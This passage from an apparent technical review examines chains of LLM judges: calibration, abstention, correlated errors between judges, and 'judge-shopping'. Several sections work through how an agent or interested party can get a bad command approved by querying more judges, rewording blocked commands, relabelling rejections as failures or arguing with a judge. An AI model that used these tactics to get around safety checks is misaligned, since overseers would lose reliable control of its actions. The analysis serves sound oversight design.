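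Compared with ordinary label probabilities, this lowered GPT-4-turbo's calibration error on AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot comparisons, from 0.217 to 0.095 and raised its AUROC from 0.642 to 0.723. For Mistral-7B, AUROC rose from 0.457 to 0.632. Jung and colleagues tested older models, so their results do not establish that current ones would gain as much.

It is also unclear how much imitating particular people contributes. When the researchers replaced the human choices in the examples with random ones, GPT-4-turbo's calibration error still fell to 0.113 and its AUROC rose to 0.705. Most of the gain on AlpacaEval therefore came from averaging over varied prompts. On TL;DR, a set of summaries, random choices also gave most of the improvement in calibration, but they raised AUROC only from 0.731 to 0.734, compared with 0.755 for real choices.

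### SCOPE: averaging over both orders

Badshah and colleagues' method, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, needs only two calls. Let p₁ be the judge's probability for answer A when A comes first, and p₂ its probability for the same answer when A comes second. The program averages them to get p̄ and calculates the uncertainty as

s = −[p̄ ln p̄ + (1 − p̄) ln(1 − p̄)].

If a judge gives 0.9 to whichever answer comes first, answer A gets a p₁ of 0.9 when it is first and a p₂ of 0.1 when it is second. Then p̄ is 0.5 and s is at its maximum of 0.69. A judge that gives answer A 0.9 in one order and 0.7 in the other has a p̄ of 0.8 and an s of 0.50. With two possible answers, s falls whenever the larger averaged probability rises, so ranking verdicts from lowest to highest s is the same as ranking them from highest to lowest by that probability. Any improvement in ranking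 therefore comes from averaging over the two orders.

For Qwen2.5-14B on MT-Bench, AUROC was 0.78 with this score, 0.70 with label probabilities from a single order and 0.60 with Jung and colleagues' method, Simulated Annotators. The 0.60 may be unfair to that method. Badshah and colleagues used the share of five simulated annotators who voted for the winning answer. That share can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1, so many verdicts tie. Jung and colleagues averaged the annotators' probabilities, which separates verdicts more finely.

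To choose a threshold, the user sets a maximum error rate α. The program then finds the most permissive threshold at which the calibration set satisfies

wrong accepted verdicts − α × all accepted verdicts ≤ −1.

With α = 0.1, ten accepted verdicts are enough if none is wrong, and each error requires ten more. Under the paper's theorem, the error rate among accepted verdicts is then at most α, averaged over possible calibration sets, if calibration and new questions are exchangeable (roughly, drawn in the same way).

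That condition is not enough. Suppose the uncertainty score is pure noise and the judge errs on 30% of questions. About 3% of the time, the ten calibration verdicts with the lowest uncertainty will all be right by luck, and the program will then accept some new verdicts. Because the score is noise, 30% of those will be wrong, not 10%. Jung and colleagues' guarantee covers this case because it allows calibration to fail with probability δ. SCOPE's guarantee holds only if the score tracks errors at least to some extent.

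In the experiments, when the target error rate was 10%, the average error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9% for every judge and dataset. Each average was taken over 1,000 random splits of the data and is so close to the target that many individual splits probably exceeded it. The table shows coverage.

| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25% | 59% | 43% |
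| Qwen2.5-14B | 50% | 89% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 50% | 98% | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54% | 94% | 58% |

The 98% coverage is less impressive than it looks, because Qwen2.5-32B erred on only 10.6% of RewardBench comparisons without abstaining and needed to drop very few to reach the target. MT-Bench was harder, and with a 5% error target, coverage there was 2% for Qwen2.5-7B and 7% for Llama-3.1-70B. Labelled examples still made a large difference. When the researchers instead accepted every verdict with a label probability of at least 0.9, 18% to 25% of the accepted verdicts on MT-Bench were wrong. The method requires label probabilities, and the tests left out ties.

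Swapping the order helps most when a judge changes its verdict but stays confident. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Li and colleagues found that 52% of the verdicts that changed with the order had a confidence of at least 0.9, and averaging both orders raised its AUROC from 0.82 to 0.91. Only three of JEV's 95 changed verdicts were that confident, and averaging barely changed its AUROC.

### JEV's confident errors

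Li and colleagues also measured the share of each judge's errors that a confidence threshold of 0.9 would miss. Judging each pair once, JEV had a confidence of at least 0.9 on 21% of its errors on RewardBench and 12% on JudgeBench. The shares were 41% and 25% for GPT-6, and 53% and 68% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

GPT-6's confident verdicts were more reliable than JEV's on JudgeBench, even though a larger share of GPT-6's errors were confident. Among verdicts with confidence of 0.9 or higher, 2.0% of GPT-6's were wrong, compared with 6.5% of JEV's. Both results are possible because GPT-6 made far fewer errors on that benchmark.

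Faulty labels make confident errors look more common than they are. When a member of the team checked disputed labels in a sample of 240 HaluEval answers, only 10 of JEV's 30 apparent errors and 4 of GPT-6's 32 remained.

JEV's confidence predicted its errors less well when the wrong answer was more elaborate. On RM-Bench, which presents the same answers in plainer and more elaborate styles, its AUROC was 0.84 when both answers had the same style and 0.76 when the wrong one was more elaborate. Among verdicts with a confidence from 0.90 to just under 0.95, the error rate was 5% in the first case and 17% in the second. On free-form responses without a reference text, JEV was right only 53.5% of the time, although its average confidence was 0.91. Its AUROC there was 0.498, about the same as chance, so no confidence threshold could make its verdicts useful.

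### The gap between real and ideal abstention

Rabanser and Papernot compare a real classifier with an ideal one that has the same overall accuracy but abstains on its wrong answers first. If a is the accuracy without abstention and c is the coverage, the ideal accuracy is

1 when c ≤ a,  and  a/c when c > a.

Take a judge that is right on 80 of 100 questions. After it abstains on 30, it is right on 63 of the remaining 70, or 90%. The ideal judge would keep only right verdicts at that coverage and score 100%, so the gap is 10 points. The researchers show that five terms together limit how large this gap can be:

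gap ≤ ambiguity + weak model + ranking + sampling + other practical errors.

Ambiguous questions and weak models are sources of error discussed earlier. The ranking term is the accuracy a judge loses by accepting some questions when its verdicts would have been more reliable on others. Sampling error comes from measuring on only n examples and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The remaining term covers imperfect training and new questions that differ from the old ones.

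Rescaling confidence doesn't reduce the ranking term if every verdict keeps its place in the order. Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. With only two labels, it cannot change the ranking. In Rabanser and Papernot's image tests, it greatly improved calibration but left the gap almost unchanged, while averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap. When Li and colleagues fitted temperature scaling to JEV on a small sample, the probabilities became more accurate on new HaluEval items but less accurate on RewardBench and JudgeBench.

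The gap also widened when the images changed, for example when tissue scans came from a different hospital. Classifiers then gave more wrong answers with high confidence. A developer who calibrates a judge on one chatbot's answers and uses it on another's takes a similar risk.

### What a chain loses to confident errors

When a judge is confidently wrong, a chain that stops at abstentions records the verdict as settled, and a chain that escalates abstentions never calls judge 2. Failover does not help, because the call succeeded. Coverage stays high, so the dashboard shows nothing unusual.

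Confident errors also set a lower limit on the chain's error rate. If judge 1 decides a share q of all questions and is wrong on a share e of those, the chain is wrong on at least q × e of all questions, however good the later judges are. With a threshold of 0.9, JEV decided 3,744 of Li and colleagues' 4,850 items, and 5.3% of those verdicts disagreed with the labels. Even a perfect second judge would have left the chain wrong on 4.1% of all items, measured against the same labels.

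Whether a better rule could avoid this loss depends on how judge 2, GPT-6, would have judged the same items. GPT-6 was right on 94.4% of the items that JEV decided, slightly less often than JEV itself, so sending them all to GPT-6 would not have raised overall accuracy. On the RM-Bench pairs with an elaborate wrong answer, the chain scored 89.1% and GPT-6 alone scored 90.1%. Raising the threshold to 0.99 closed that gap, but the chain then sent 76% of the pairs to GPT-6.

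The loss could grow if the chain supplies rewards for training. If a model learned to write elaborate wrong answers, the first judge would sometimes approve them with confidence and not pass them to the stronger judge. Training would then reinforce the style that misleads the first judge.

To find confident errors, developers have to check some verdicts however confident the judge was. If 5% of the accepted verdicts are wrong, a random sample of 100 will contain about five errors, and the chance that it contains none is 0.6%. Developers should sample each kind of question separately, because an overall average that includes many easy comparisons can hide a high error rate on elaborate answers or free-form prose.

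## Whether the next judge adds information

Escalation raises accuracy only if judge 2 correctly grades answers that judge 1 would have misgraded. The judges' overall accuracy does not show whether this happens. Suppose two judges grade the same 100 answers and each gets 80 right. The table gives invented figures for two ways their errors could overlap.

| | Independent errors: judge 2 right | Independent errors: judge 2 wrong | Shared errors: judge 2 right | Shared errors: judge 2 wrong |
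|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 right | 64 | 16 | 78 | 2 |
| Judge 1 wrong | 16 | 4 | 2 | 18 |

Suppose judge 1 abstains on 30 answers and would have been wrong on 15 of them. If the judges' errors are independent, judge 2 is right 80% of the time, whether or not judge 1 would have been. It corrects 12 of the 15 errors but gets 3 of the other 15 answers wrong, so accuracy rises from 80% to 89%. If the judges share errors, judge 2 is right on only a tenth of the answers judge 1 gets wrong. It corrects 1.5 errors on average and introduces about 0.4, so the same 30 calls raise accuracy only to about 81%.

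*Error correlation* measures this overlap. It is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when both judges err on exactly the same questions. If each judge errs on a share e of questions and both err on a share b, then

error correlation = (b − e²) / (e(1 − e)).

In the table, e is 0.2. The correlation is 0 on the left, where b is 0.04, and 0.875 on the right, where b is 0.18.

### Different designs, same errors

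A judge built differently might make different errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested this on nine test sets from seven benchmarks with human judgments, with 5,003 pairs of a submission and a criterion in total. In two of the sets, judges decide whether an answer meets a criterion. In the other seven, they mostly give a rating, such as how interesting a chatbot's reply is. The two decision models, JEV and Perplexity's Decider, return only probabilities. The three language-model judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, are lower-priced models that reason before they answer. Every judge read the same criterion texts.

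The researchers took JEV's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven rating sets, 84 in all, and checked what the three language models had answered. Of their 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated JEV's wrong answer. Some repetition is expected, because judges that all grade harshly will often pick the same low rating. To estimate how much, the researchers measured how often each language model gave that wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label. Based on those rates, 50.3% of the verdicts would repeat JEV's answer if the errors were otherwise independent. For the Decider's most confident errors, 86.5% of the language models' verdicts repeated the wrong answer, compared with an expected 47.9%.

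Stronger settings changed little. At high reasoning effort, the language models repeated 97.2% of JEV's confident errors, and higher-priced models from the same three companies repeated 94.8%.

Some of these errors may be on questions where people disagree. On the six rating sets with several human raters per item, the raters disagreed on 62 of JEV's 72 confident errors. But disagreement cannot explain the result on HealthBench, the set of medical conversations. Physicians were unanimous on 11 of the 12 confident errors sampled there, yet the language models repeated JEV's answer in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with 10 expected.

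A judge can also replace one error with another. On ELLIPSE, the set of student essays, the language models gave the Decider's wrong rating in 16 of 36 verdicts, slightly fewer than expected if the judges were independent. The other 20 verdicts were further below the human rating than the Decider's.

### Where a chain's gain comes from

On an escalated question, the chain's verdict is judge 2's verdict. The chain can therefore beat judge 2 only on the questions where it keeps judge 1's verdict:

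chain's accuracy − judge 2's accuracy = share kept × (judge 1's accuracy on kept questions − judge 2's accuracy on the same questions).

The table shows how many items only one of the two judges got right, for four chains that start with JEV. The researchers chose each threshold in hindsight to give the highest accuracy.

| Test set and judge 2 | Escalated: only JEV right | Escalated: only judge 2 right | Kept: only JEV right | Kept: only judge 2 right |
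|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (assistant replies), Gemini | 14 | 36 | 14 | 12 |
| FED-Turn (dialogue turns), Gemini | 27 | 51 | 10 | 8 |
| LFQA (long answers), Luna | 15 | 27 | 2 | 0 |
| USR-PC (chat replies), Gemini | 6 | 23 | 10 | 6 |

Judge 2 does clearly better than JEV on the escalated items, so each chain beats JEV alone. The two judges do almost equally well on the kept items, so each chain barely beats judge 2 alone. On HelpSteer2, for example, JEV gets two more of the kept items right than Gemini does, which puts the chain 0.6 points ahead of Gemini across all 352 items.

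With a looser threshold on the same set, Gemini alone was right on 16 of the escalated items and JEV alone on one. The chain still scored 52.8%, below Gemini's 54.3%, because Gemini was also slightly better on the items where the chain kept JEV's answer.

Even with the best thresholds chosen in hindsight, chains with lower-priced fallbacks beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, with a JEV-first chain whose language models ran at high reasoning effort. At the default settings, the largest gain was 2.0 points for JEV-first chains and 1.7 for Decider-first ones. When the researchers instead chose thresholds on half the data and tested them on the other half, JEV-first chains trailed the best single judge on six of the nine sets, by 0.1 to 7.3 points. On seven sets, however, a JEV-first chain tuned to match the best language model cost less than half as much.

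The best single judge could be the decision model itself, asked the question in another format. On ELLIPSE, a chain that began with the Decider far outscored every language model. But even the best such chain was 3.7 points less accurate than the Decider alone when the Decider was asked to place each essay on a scale.

### Repeated votes and mixed panels

The simplest way to get a second opinion is to ask the same model again. Yang and colleagues formed juries by sampling one model several times at temperature 0.7, which varies its replies, and taking a majority vote. On LLMBar, the set of deliberately tricky comparisons, error correlations within each Qwen3 model's jury ranged from 0.944 to 0.972. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy was 0.463 with one vote, 0.475 with three and 0.482 with five.

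That model is a poor test of voting, because pooling independent votes from a judge that is wrong more often than right should make the result worse. Five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%. Qwen3-32B, which is right 67.8% of the time, gives a clearer comparison. Five independent votes would raise its accuracy to about 81%, but with an error correlation of 0.95, Yang and colleagues' formula predicts about 68%, no better than one vote. Their formula predicted the accuracy of real juries on LLMBar with a median error of 0.8 points, compared with 7.8 points when assuming independence.

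Juries of MiniMax models had lower correlations, between 0.664 and 0.706. Juries that mixed model families also fell short of what independent votes would give.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far a varied panel falls short. Nine judges from seven model families answered three sets of 1,000 questions about language, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Each question had labels from 100 people, and the majority's label counted as right. If k judges have an average error correlation φ, their votes carry about as much information as

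k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. On the main set φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. However many such judges a developer adds, the total cannot exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6. For two judges the formula gives 1.44, so the second adds less than half an independent vote.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the main set, and its best member on 71.8%. On the other two sets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Choosing judges from different companies helped little, and the most correlated pair, at 0.603, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

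Other judges' errors can overlap less. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges had an average error correlation of 0.206 on RewardBench, which made them equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. But changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

These figures come from votes pooled over all questions. A chain calls judge 2 only on questions where judge 1 is unsure, and the overlap may be smaller on those questions.

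### Copies, complements and specialists

Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, classify a judge by what it adds to the judges already called. A *copy* adds nothing useful, so the program does not call it. A *complement* adds information across all questions, so the program always calls it. A *specialist* helps mainly on one kind of question, so the program calls it only for those questions. A judge's role depends on the rest of the panel, so it can become a copy once a similar judge has joined.

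The researchers predict the correct label from the available verdicts and measure what a new judge adds by how much its verdict lowers the average squared error. Suppose 80% of the answers that judge 1 passes are good. The best prediction for each is 0.8, which gives an average squared error of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If judge 2 splits these answers into two equal groups, one 95% good and the other 65% good, the average squared error falls to 0.1375, a gain of 0.0225. If judge 2 passes all of them too, the prediction stays at 0.8 and the gain is zero.

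The method selects judges on one part of a labelled set and tests the result on another. In the main experiments, it added a judge only if the squared error fell by more than 0.005. On LLMBar, the best single judge was right on 68.2% of comparisons, and a policy that called 3.46 judges on average was right on 73.3%. Calling all seven gave only 66.9%. With a stricter threshold for adding judges, the policy called two on average and was right on 74.4%, so adding one well-chosen judge was enough to get the whole gain.

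Some of these judges were specialists for particular types of LLMBar comparison, such as those with an adversarial wrong answer. The dataset labels these types, but a developer grading ordinary chatbot output would first have to identify them. The choice of specialist also varied across ten random splits, with the most common pairings of judge and type appearing in only five or six.

On Arena100K, a set of human preferences between chatbot responses, the policy stopped after one judge and was 62.6% accurate. Calling all seven judges lowered accuracy to 61.9%. A more elaborate way to combine all seven verdicts reduced the squared error slightly, from 0.232 to 0.229, but required seven judge calls instead of one.

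The researchers also added four exact copies of one judge to the LLMBar pool. Their policy ignored the copies, but a jury that weighted judges by estimated reliability got worse, because it counted the same opinion five times.

The best judge to call next can depend on whether the previous call ended in an abstention or a failure. If judge 1 abstains, a copy of it is a poor choice for escalation because it is likely to be uncertain about the same case. If judge 1 times out, a copy on another provider's servers is a good failover because it can supply nearly the same verdict.

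### Why the chain from JEV to GPT-6 did better

Li and colleagues also started their chain with JEV, but the chain slightly outscored its strong judge, GPT-6 Astra, on their main test. One reason is the strength of GPT-6, the second judge, which was right on 93.1% of JudgeBench pairs, compared with 78.6% for JEV. GPT-6 was right on 60 of the 75 pairs that JEV got wrong. Both judges got the other 15 wrong, about three times as many as expected if their errors were independent (an error correlation of roughly 0.27). GPT-6 could still correct most of JEV's errors because it made so few of its own.

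The language models in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* had no such lead. Across all the items they scored, Luna was right on 50.1%, DeepSeek on 51.0% and Gemini on 57.3%, compared with 51.1% for JEV. The higher-priced models were right on 52.2% to 55.4%, so paying more did not make judge 2 much better.

The type of task helps to explain this. On JudgeBench's mathematics, code and logic tasks, a model that can reason has an advantage over one that answers at once. On logic puzzles, JEV was right 68.4% of the time and GPT-6 95.9%. The two were within about two points of each other on tasks where a judge could reach a verdict just by reading the text, such as judging chat quality or checking claims against supplied evidence.

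The rating sets depend more on how people used the scale. When rating dialogue depth, JEV and all three language models matched the human label on only 4% of dialogues, compared with 58.4% for a typical human rater. The raters may have followed conventions that the criterion text left out and that another judge could not work out by reasoning. The researchers treat this explanation as tentative. It does not account for the Decider, which matched the ELLIPSE labels almost as often as a human rater did, although none of its listed training sources names that dataset.

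The two studies also set different baselines. Li and colleagues compared their chain with GPT-6, while the other used the best single judge on each test set, chosen after the results were in. By that stricter standard, most of the JEV chain's gain disappears. Across 4,850 judgments, the chain from JEV to GPT-6 was right on 90.2%, GPT-5.6 Sol alone on 91.1%, and a chain from JEV to Sol on 91.2%. On a set of chemistry answers, a chain from JEV to Gemini beat Gemini by 4.5 points but finished 0.4 points below JEV asked in a different format. Both studies therefore support using a chain to save money more than to raise accuracy.

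The 96.0% figure is also of little use for judging escalated questions. JEV's confidence was at least 0.89 on all 84 of those errors, so a chain would usually keep JEV's answers instead of escalating. On the rating sets, the language models repeated 84.5% of JEV's most confident errors but only 29.2% of its least confident ones. Some of the answers that differed from JEV's were also wrong, but the best chain's second judge was more accurate than JEV on the escalated items in all nine test sets.

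Li and colleagues' data follow the same pattern. When JEV's confidence was 1, JEV and GPT-6 were right or wrong together on all but two of 2,332 items. When JEV's confidence was below 0.6, GPT-6 was right on 63 of the 96 items that JEV got wrong. It was also wrong on about 32 of the 118 items that JEV got right, so new errors offset about half of the corrections. Passing an abstention to another judge can therefore still help, even when the two judges share confident errors.

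### What can make a second look informative

A second look is more likely to help if it brings something that judge 1 lacked, such as search results, a missing reference answer or, for a rating scale, sample essays that show what each level means. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* recommends such examples for some scales but does not test them. One result hints that they could help. The Decider, whose training data included labels from HelpSteer2, matched the human ratings there 63.1% of the time, compared with 54.6% for the best language model.

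A checking tool can supply a different kind of evidence. To judge a set of short Python programs, Zhu and colleagues included a test-running program as one of the available judges, at a tenth of the price of a model call. Their policy was right on 99.0% of the programs, compared with 97.7% for the best single judge. The correct labels also came from tests, which favors the tool, but running code can expose a bug that several models miss when reading the code.

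A specialist is useful if the program can tell which questions to send to it, which judge 1's confidence alone does not reveal.

A person may bring more independent judgment than another model. In Kohli's data, ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, while the nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5. The comparison somewhat favors people, because the majority label from the same group of annotators was treated as the right answer. A person also needs the relevant knowledge, as the non-expert reader in the astronomy pilot showed.

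A developer can test a candidate judge 2 before building the chain by running it on labelled questions that judge 1 would abstain on. If a threshold causes the abstentions, judge 1 still has a provisional verdict, and the developer can count how many wrong verdicts judge 2 corrects and how many right ones it replaces with wrong ones. Correcting 30 verdicts and spoiling 5 would be strong evidence that judge 2 helps, but 20 against 15 could easily be chance. If judge 1 returns only "Unknown", there is no verdict to correct, so the developer has to decide whether judge 2 is right often enough on those questions to be better than leaving them open.

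## When passing a question on becomes judge-shopping

A second judge may bring new information, but it is also another chance to get a desired verdict. *Judge-shopping* means seeking more judges, or choosing among them, to get that verdict. Its log can look much like an honest chain's, since both can show that judge 1 did not approve, the program called judge 2, and judge 2 approved. But a shopper calls judge 2 because judge 1 did not approve, rather than because judge 1 could not decide, as an honest chain would.

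### One bad command and three judges

Suppose an agent asks to run a command it should not run, and three judges are available to check the command. In this invented example, each judge independently approves such a command with probability 0.05, rejects it with probability 0.55 and abstains with probability 0.40.

Under neutral escalation, the program calls the next judge only after an abstention and stops at the first verdict, whatever it is. Judge 2 sees 40% of the bad commands and judge 3 sees 16%, so the chain approves a share of

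0.05 × (1 + 0.40 + 0.16) = 0.078.

The chain approves 7.8% of bad commands, compared with 5% for one judge. But it also rejects more of them, 85.8% instead of 55%, because it leaves fewer undecided. The error rate among its verdicts is 0.078/0.936, or 8.3%, the same as for a single judge (0.05/0.60).

Now suppose someone who wants the command to run keeps asking until a judge approves. This fails only if none of the three approves, which has a probability of 0.95³, or 0.857. The bad command therefore gets through 14.3% of the time. In general, if each judge approves with probability p and the shopper can call k independent judges, the chance of an approval is

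1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Judges available | Approved when the first verdict stands | Approved when someone asks until a judge approves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 7.8% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 8.2% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 8.3% | 64.2% |

With more judges, the neutral chain levels off at 8.3%, while the shopper's chance keeps rising toward 100%.

Shopping also makes an approval less informative. Suppose each judge approves a good command with probability 0.55 and rejects it with probability 0.05, and those two figures are swapped for a bad command. When the first verdict stands, an approval is 11 times as likely for a good command as for a bad one, the same as with one judge. When someone can ask all three judges and needs only one approval, good commands get through 90.9% of the time and bad ones 14.3%, so the ratio falls to 6.4.

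### Commands that are hard for every judge

Real judges often struggle with the same items. Suppose half of the bad commands are plainly bad, and each judge approves them with probability 0.01, rejects them with probability 0.89 and abstains with probability 0.10. The other half hide the damage inside a script, and each judge approves them with probability 0.09, rejects them with probability 0.21 and abstains with probability 0.70. Across both kinds, each judge still approves 5% of bad commands on average, rejects 55% and abstains on 40%.

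| | Approved when the first verdict stands | Error rate among those verdicts | Approved when someone asks until a judge approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judges | 7.8% | 8.3% | 14.3% |
| Judges that find the same commands hard | 10.4% | 12.6% | 13.8% |

The neutral chain gets worse because seven in eight of the commands that reach judge 2 are now of the hidden kind. Judge 2 is wrong in 21% of its verdicts on bad commands, and judge 3 in 28%. A neutral rule keeps anyone from selecting for approval, but later judges can still be unreliable on the questions they receive. The remedy is to calibrate each judge on the questions that earlier judges leave open.

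When judges find the same questions difficult, the shopper gains slightly less, because a later judge is more likely to repeat an earlier rejection. If all the judges always returned the same verdict, the shopper would gain nothing.

### Conditions for neutral escalation

Escalation is neutral, rather than judge-shopping, when the developer fixes the order of the judges in advance, approvals and rejections are both final, nobody with a stake in the result chooses the next judge, and the program logs every call.

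The order of the judges matters even if the chain escalates only abstentions. Suppose three models could serve as judge 2, and they approve bad commands 2%, 5% and 15% of the time. Choosing among them at random would give an average of 7.3%, but someone who wants an approval can pick the third model and raise the rate to 15%.

If only one kind of verdict is final, further calls make that verdict more likely. In Anthropic's two-stage check on its coding agent, the second stage reviews only blocked actions, and it increased the number of dangerous actions that got through. Anthropic fixed the procedure in advance and the agent does not choose the judge, so this isn't judge-shopping. But the developer of such a check has to measure the error rate of both stages together, as Anthropic did. Finality must also apply to the item and not just to the call, because an agent that can slightly reword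 a blocked command and resubmit it gets another chance at approval each time.

A party with a stake in the outcome may gain by choosing a sympathetic judge. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four open-weight families judge one another's answers in 9,312 comparisons. After separating favoritism from answer quality, they found that each family favored its own models' answers by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Changing the panel's makeup altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes relative to a panel balanced between families.

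Without a full log, nobody can tell how many calls came before an approval. In the first table, a bad command has a 5% chance of approval from one call and a 64.2% chance from up to twenty, but an approval looks the same in either case.

*Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) gives an example of neutral practice. The researchers wrote down the rule for verdicts and the trigger for escalation before seeing any results. They also chose a second judge known for severe grading, to check whether their conclusions would still hold.

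### Calling an unwelcome verdict an error

Failover needs the same conditions, because someone has to decide what counts as a failure. Suppose a judge clearly rejects a command but leaves a closing bracket out of its reply. A developer who wants an approval can label the reply "unusable output" and try another judge. If the developer does this with every rejection, the chain becomes the shopping procedure, and with three independent judges it approves 14.3% of bad commands. Relabelling one rejection in five raises approvals from 7.8% to 8.9%, and the error rate among verdicts from 8.3% to 10.2%.

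Judge-shopping can also happen unintentionally. If a judge writes longer explanations for rejections than for approvals, an output limit will cut off more of the rejections, and retries will then favor approval.

Drug manufacturers face a similar temptation when a batch fails a laboratory test. BioPharm International, a trade magazine, describes "testing into compliance", in which a manufacturer retests a batch until one sample passes and then accepts the whole batch on that result. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) says that a manufacturer should not blame a failing result on laboratory error unless an investigation clearly establishes the cause. An analyst who spills a sample should document the spill immediately and not finish the test just to see the result.

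The developer of a chain of judges should likewise identify failures without looking at the verdict. This is easy for a timeout or a lost connection. It is harder for unreadable output, because a person may be able to see the verdict even when the parser cannot extract it. The developer should set the parsing rules before the run, keep every raw reply and check whether the discarded ones contain more rejections than approvals. The FDA guidance treats frequent laboratory errors as a sign of a deeper problem, and developers should treat frequent "failures" on rejections the same way.

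### Asking the same judge again

How much a shopper can gain depends on how often another call returns a different verdict. In the main study by Ayyagari, four judges each made the same comparisons ten times at temperature 0. The chance that two runs gave different verdicts on a comparison ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user requests, to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AlpacaEval 2, another set of requests. It was 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on Arena-Hard.

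These averages understate how much shopping is possible. Gemini returned the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the other 12.5%, any two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. One extra run would therefore change about 5% of Gemini's verdicts, but someone who ran it ten times could choose between verdicts on 12.5% of comparisons. With Haiku, they could do so on only about 0.4%.

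In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) found more variation when GPT-4.1 judged two models' answers to 500 prompts from a newer version of Arena-Hard. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and the average of its two replies gave a win, a loss or a tie. Between identical runs at temperature 0, 21.2% of these outcomes changed. The overall score moved by only about one point because the changes mostly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved toward one model and 49 toward the other, so a shopper who preferred the first model and could choose a run for each prompt would keep only the 56 changes in its favor.

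The changes occurred mostly on close calls. Rerunning the judge changed 43.4% of the outcomes where it had shown no preference, but only about 5% of those where its preference was strongest.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two small OpenAI models judge 29 closely matched pairs of answers 50 times each at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict. On 28% of the pairs, more than a fifth differed. If exactly a fifth differ, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five calls will return a verdict other than the most common one. Some of this variation may come from the order of the answers, which changed at random between trials.

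Repeated calls can also make a verdict more reliable. Yagubyan found that a majority vote over 11 calls matched the majority over all 50 calls about 95% of the time. With the same judge and prompt, a developer who always makes 11 calls and takes the majority is reducing noise, while one who makes up to 11 calls and stops at the first approval is judge-shopping.

### Arguing with the judge

A shopper can also stay with one judge and dispute its verdict. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, tested this on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with 100 pairs of answers. When they repeated the original request, 2 of 200 verdicts changed. When they asked the judge to reconsider without favoring either answer, no verdicts changed. But when they argued for the answer the judge had not chosen, 49% of verdicts reversed. The most effective argument, that outside experts disagreed, reversed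 74%.

Most of these reversals made the verdicts worse. Where human preferences were available, 64% moved away from them. About two thirds of the original verdicts were right. The challenges overturned 45% of those and 54% of the wrong ones, so out of every 100 verdicts they corrected roughly 17 and spoiled roughly 31.

The size of the effect is uncertain. In a second test, the researchers chose which answer to argue for without regard to the judge's first verdict, and only 19.4% of verdicts changed. About half of those challenges probably opposed the first verdict. If they had worked as well as those in the first test, they alone would have reversed about 24% of all verdicts. The challenges in the second test also moved verdicts away from the recommended answer as often as toward it.

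A shopper may only need to unsettle a judge, because they can stop as soon as the desired verdict appears. When the researchers made three challenges in a row, 10.2% of verdicts differed from the original after the first, 39.0% after the second and 18.6% after the third. Someone who stopped after the second challenge would have kept many reversals that the third undid. The judges' reported confidence was of little help in spotting fragile verdicts, because it was at least 70 out of 100 every time. Both judges are old models from the same family, and newer models may resist challenges better.

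### Changing the prompt or the model

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested 60 judge designs, made from ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. The judges checked 600 answers to difficult questions against reference answers. Accuracy varied little, from 92.7% to 98.3%, but the kinds of errors varied a lot. With a minimal prompt, 81.3% of errors were wrong answers that the judge marked correct, compared with 52.4% with a long, detailed prompt. Changing the model shifted this share by up to 56.1 percentage points.

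The judges were wrong on only about 3.5% of answers, so the 28.9-point difference between prompts affects roughly 1% of all answers. That could matter to a developer who needs one particular answer to pass, but it would barely change an average score.

There is more room for judge-shopping on disputed answers. Two judge designs that differed only in the model disagreed on 4.1% of all answers, but on 36.5% of the 47 that the researchers classed as ambiguous. The second figure is high partly by definition, because they called an answer ambiguous when fewer than 90% of the designs agreed on it.

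In Yorke's study, an instruction to return a label without reasoning changed 41.6% of outcomes. Most of these became ties, which rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of all outcomes, and only 4.0% of prompts switched from one winner to the other. This instruction would help someone who wanted to turn losses into ties, but not someone who needed wins. An instruction to put accuracy first changed 26.9% of outcomes but barely affected the overall score. Its rate of change was 6.7 percentage points higher than the average from rerunning the two prompts.

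### Choosing the judge after seeing the results

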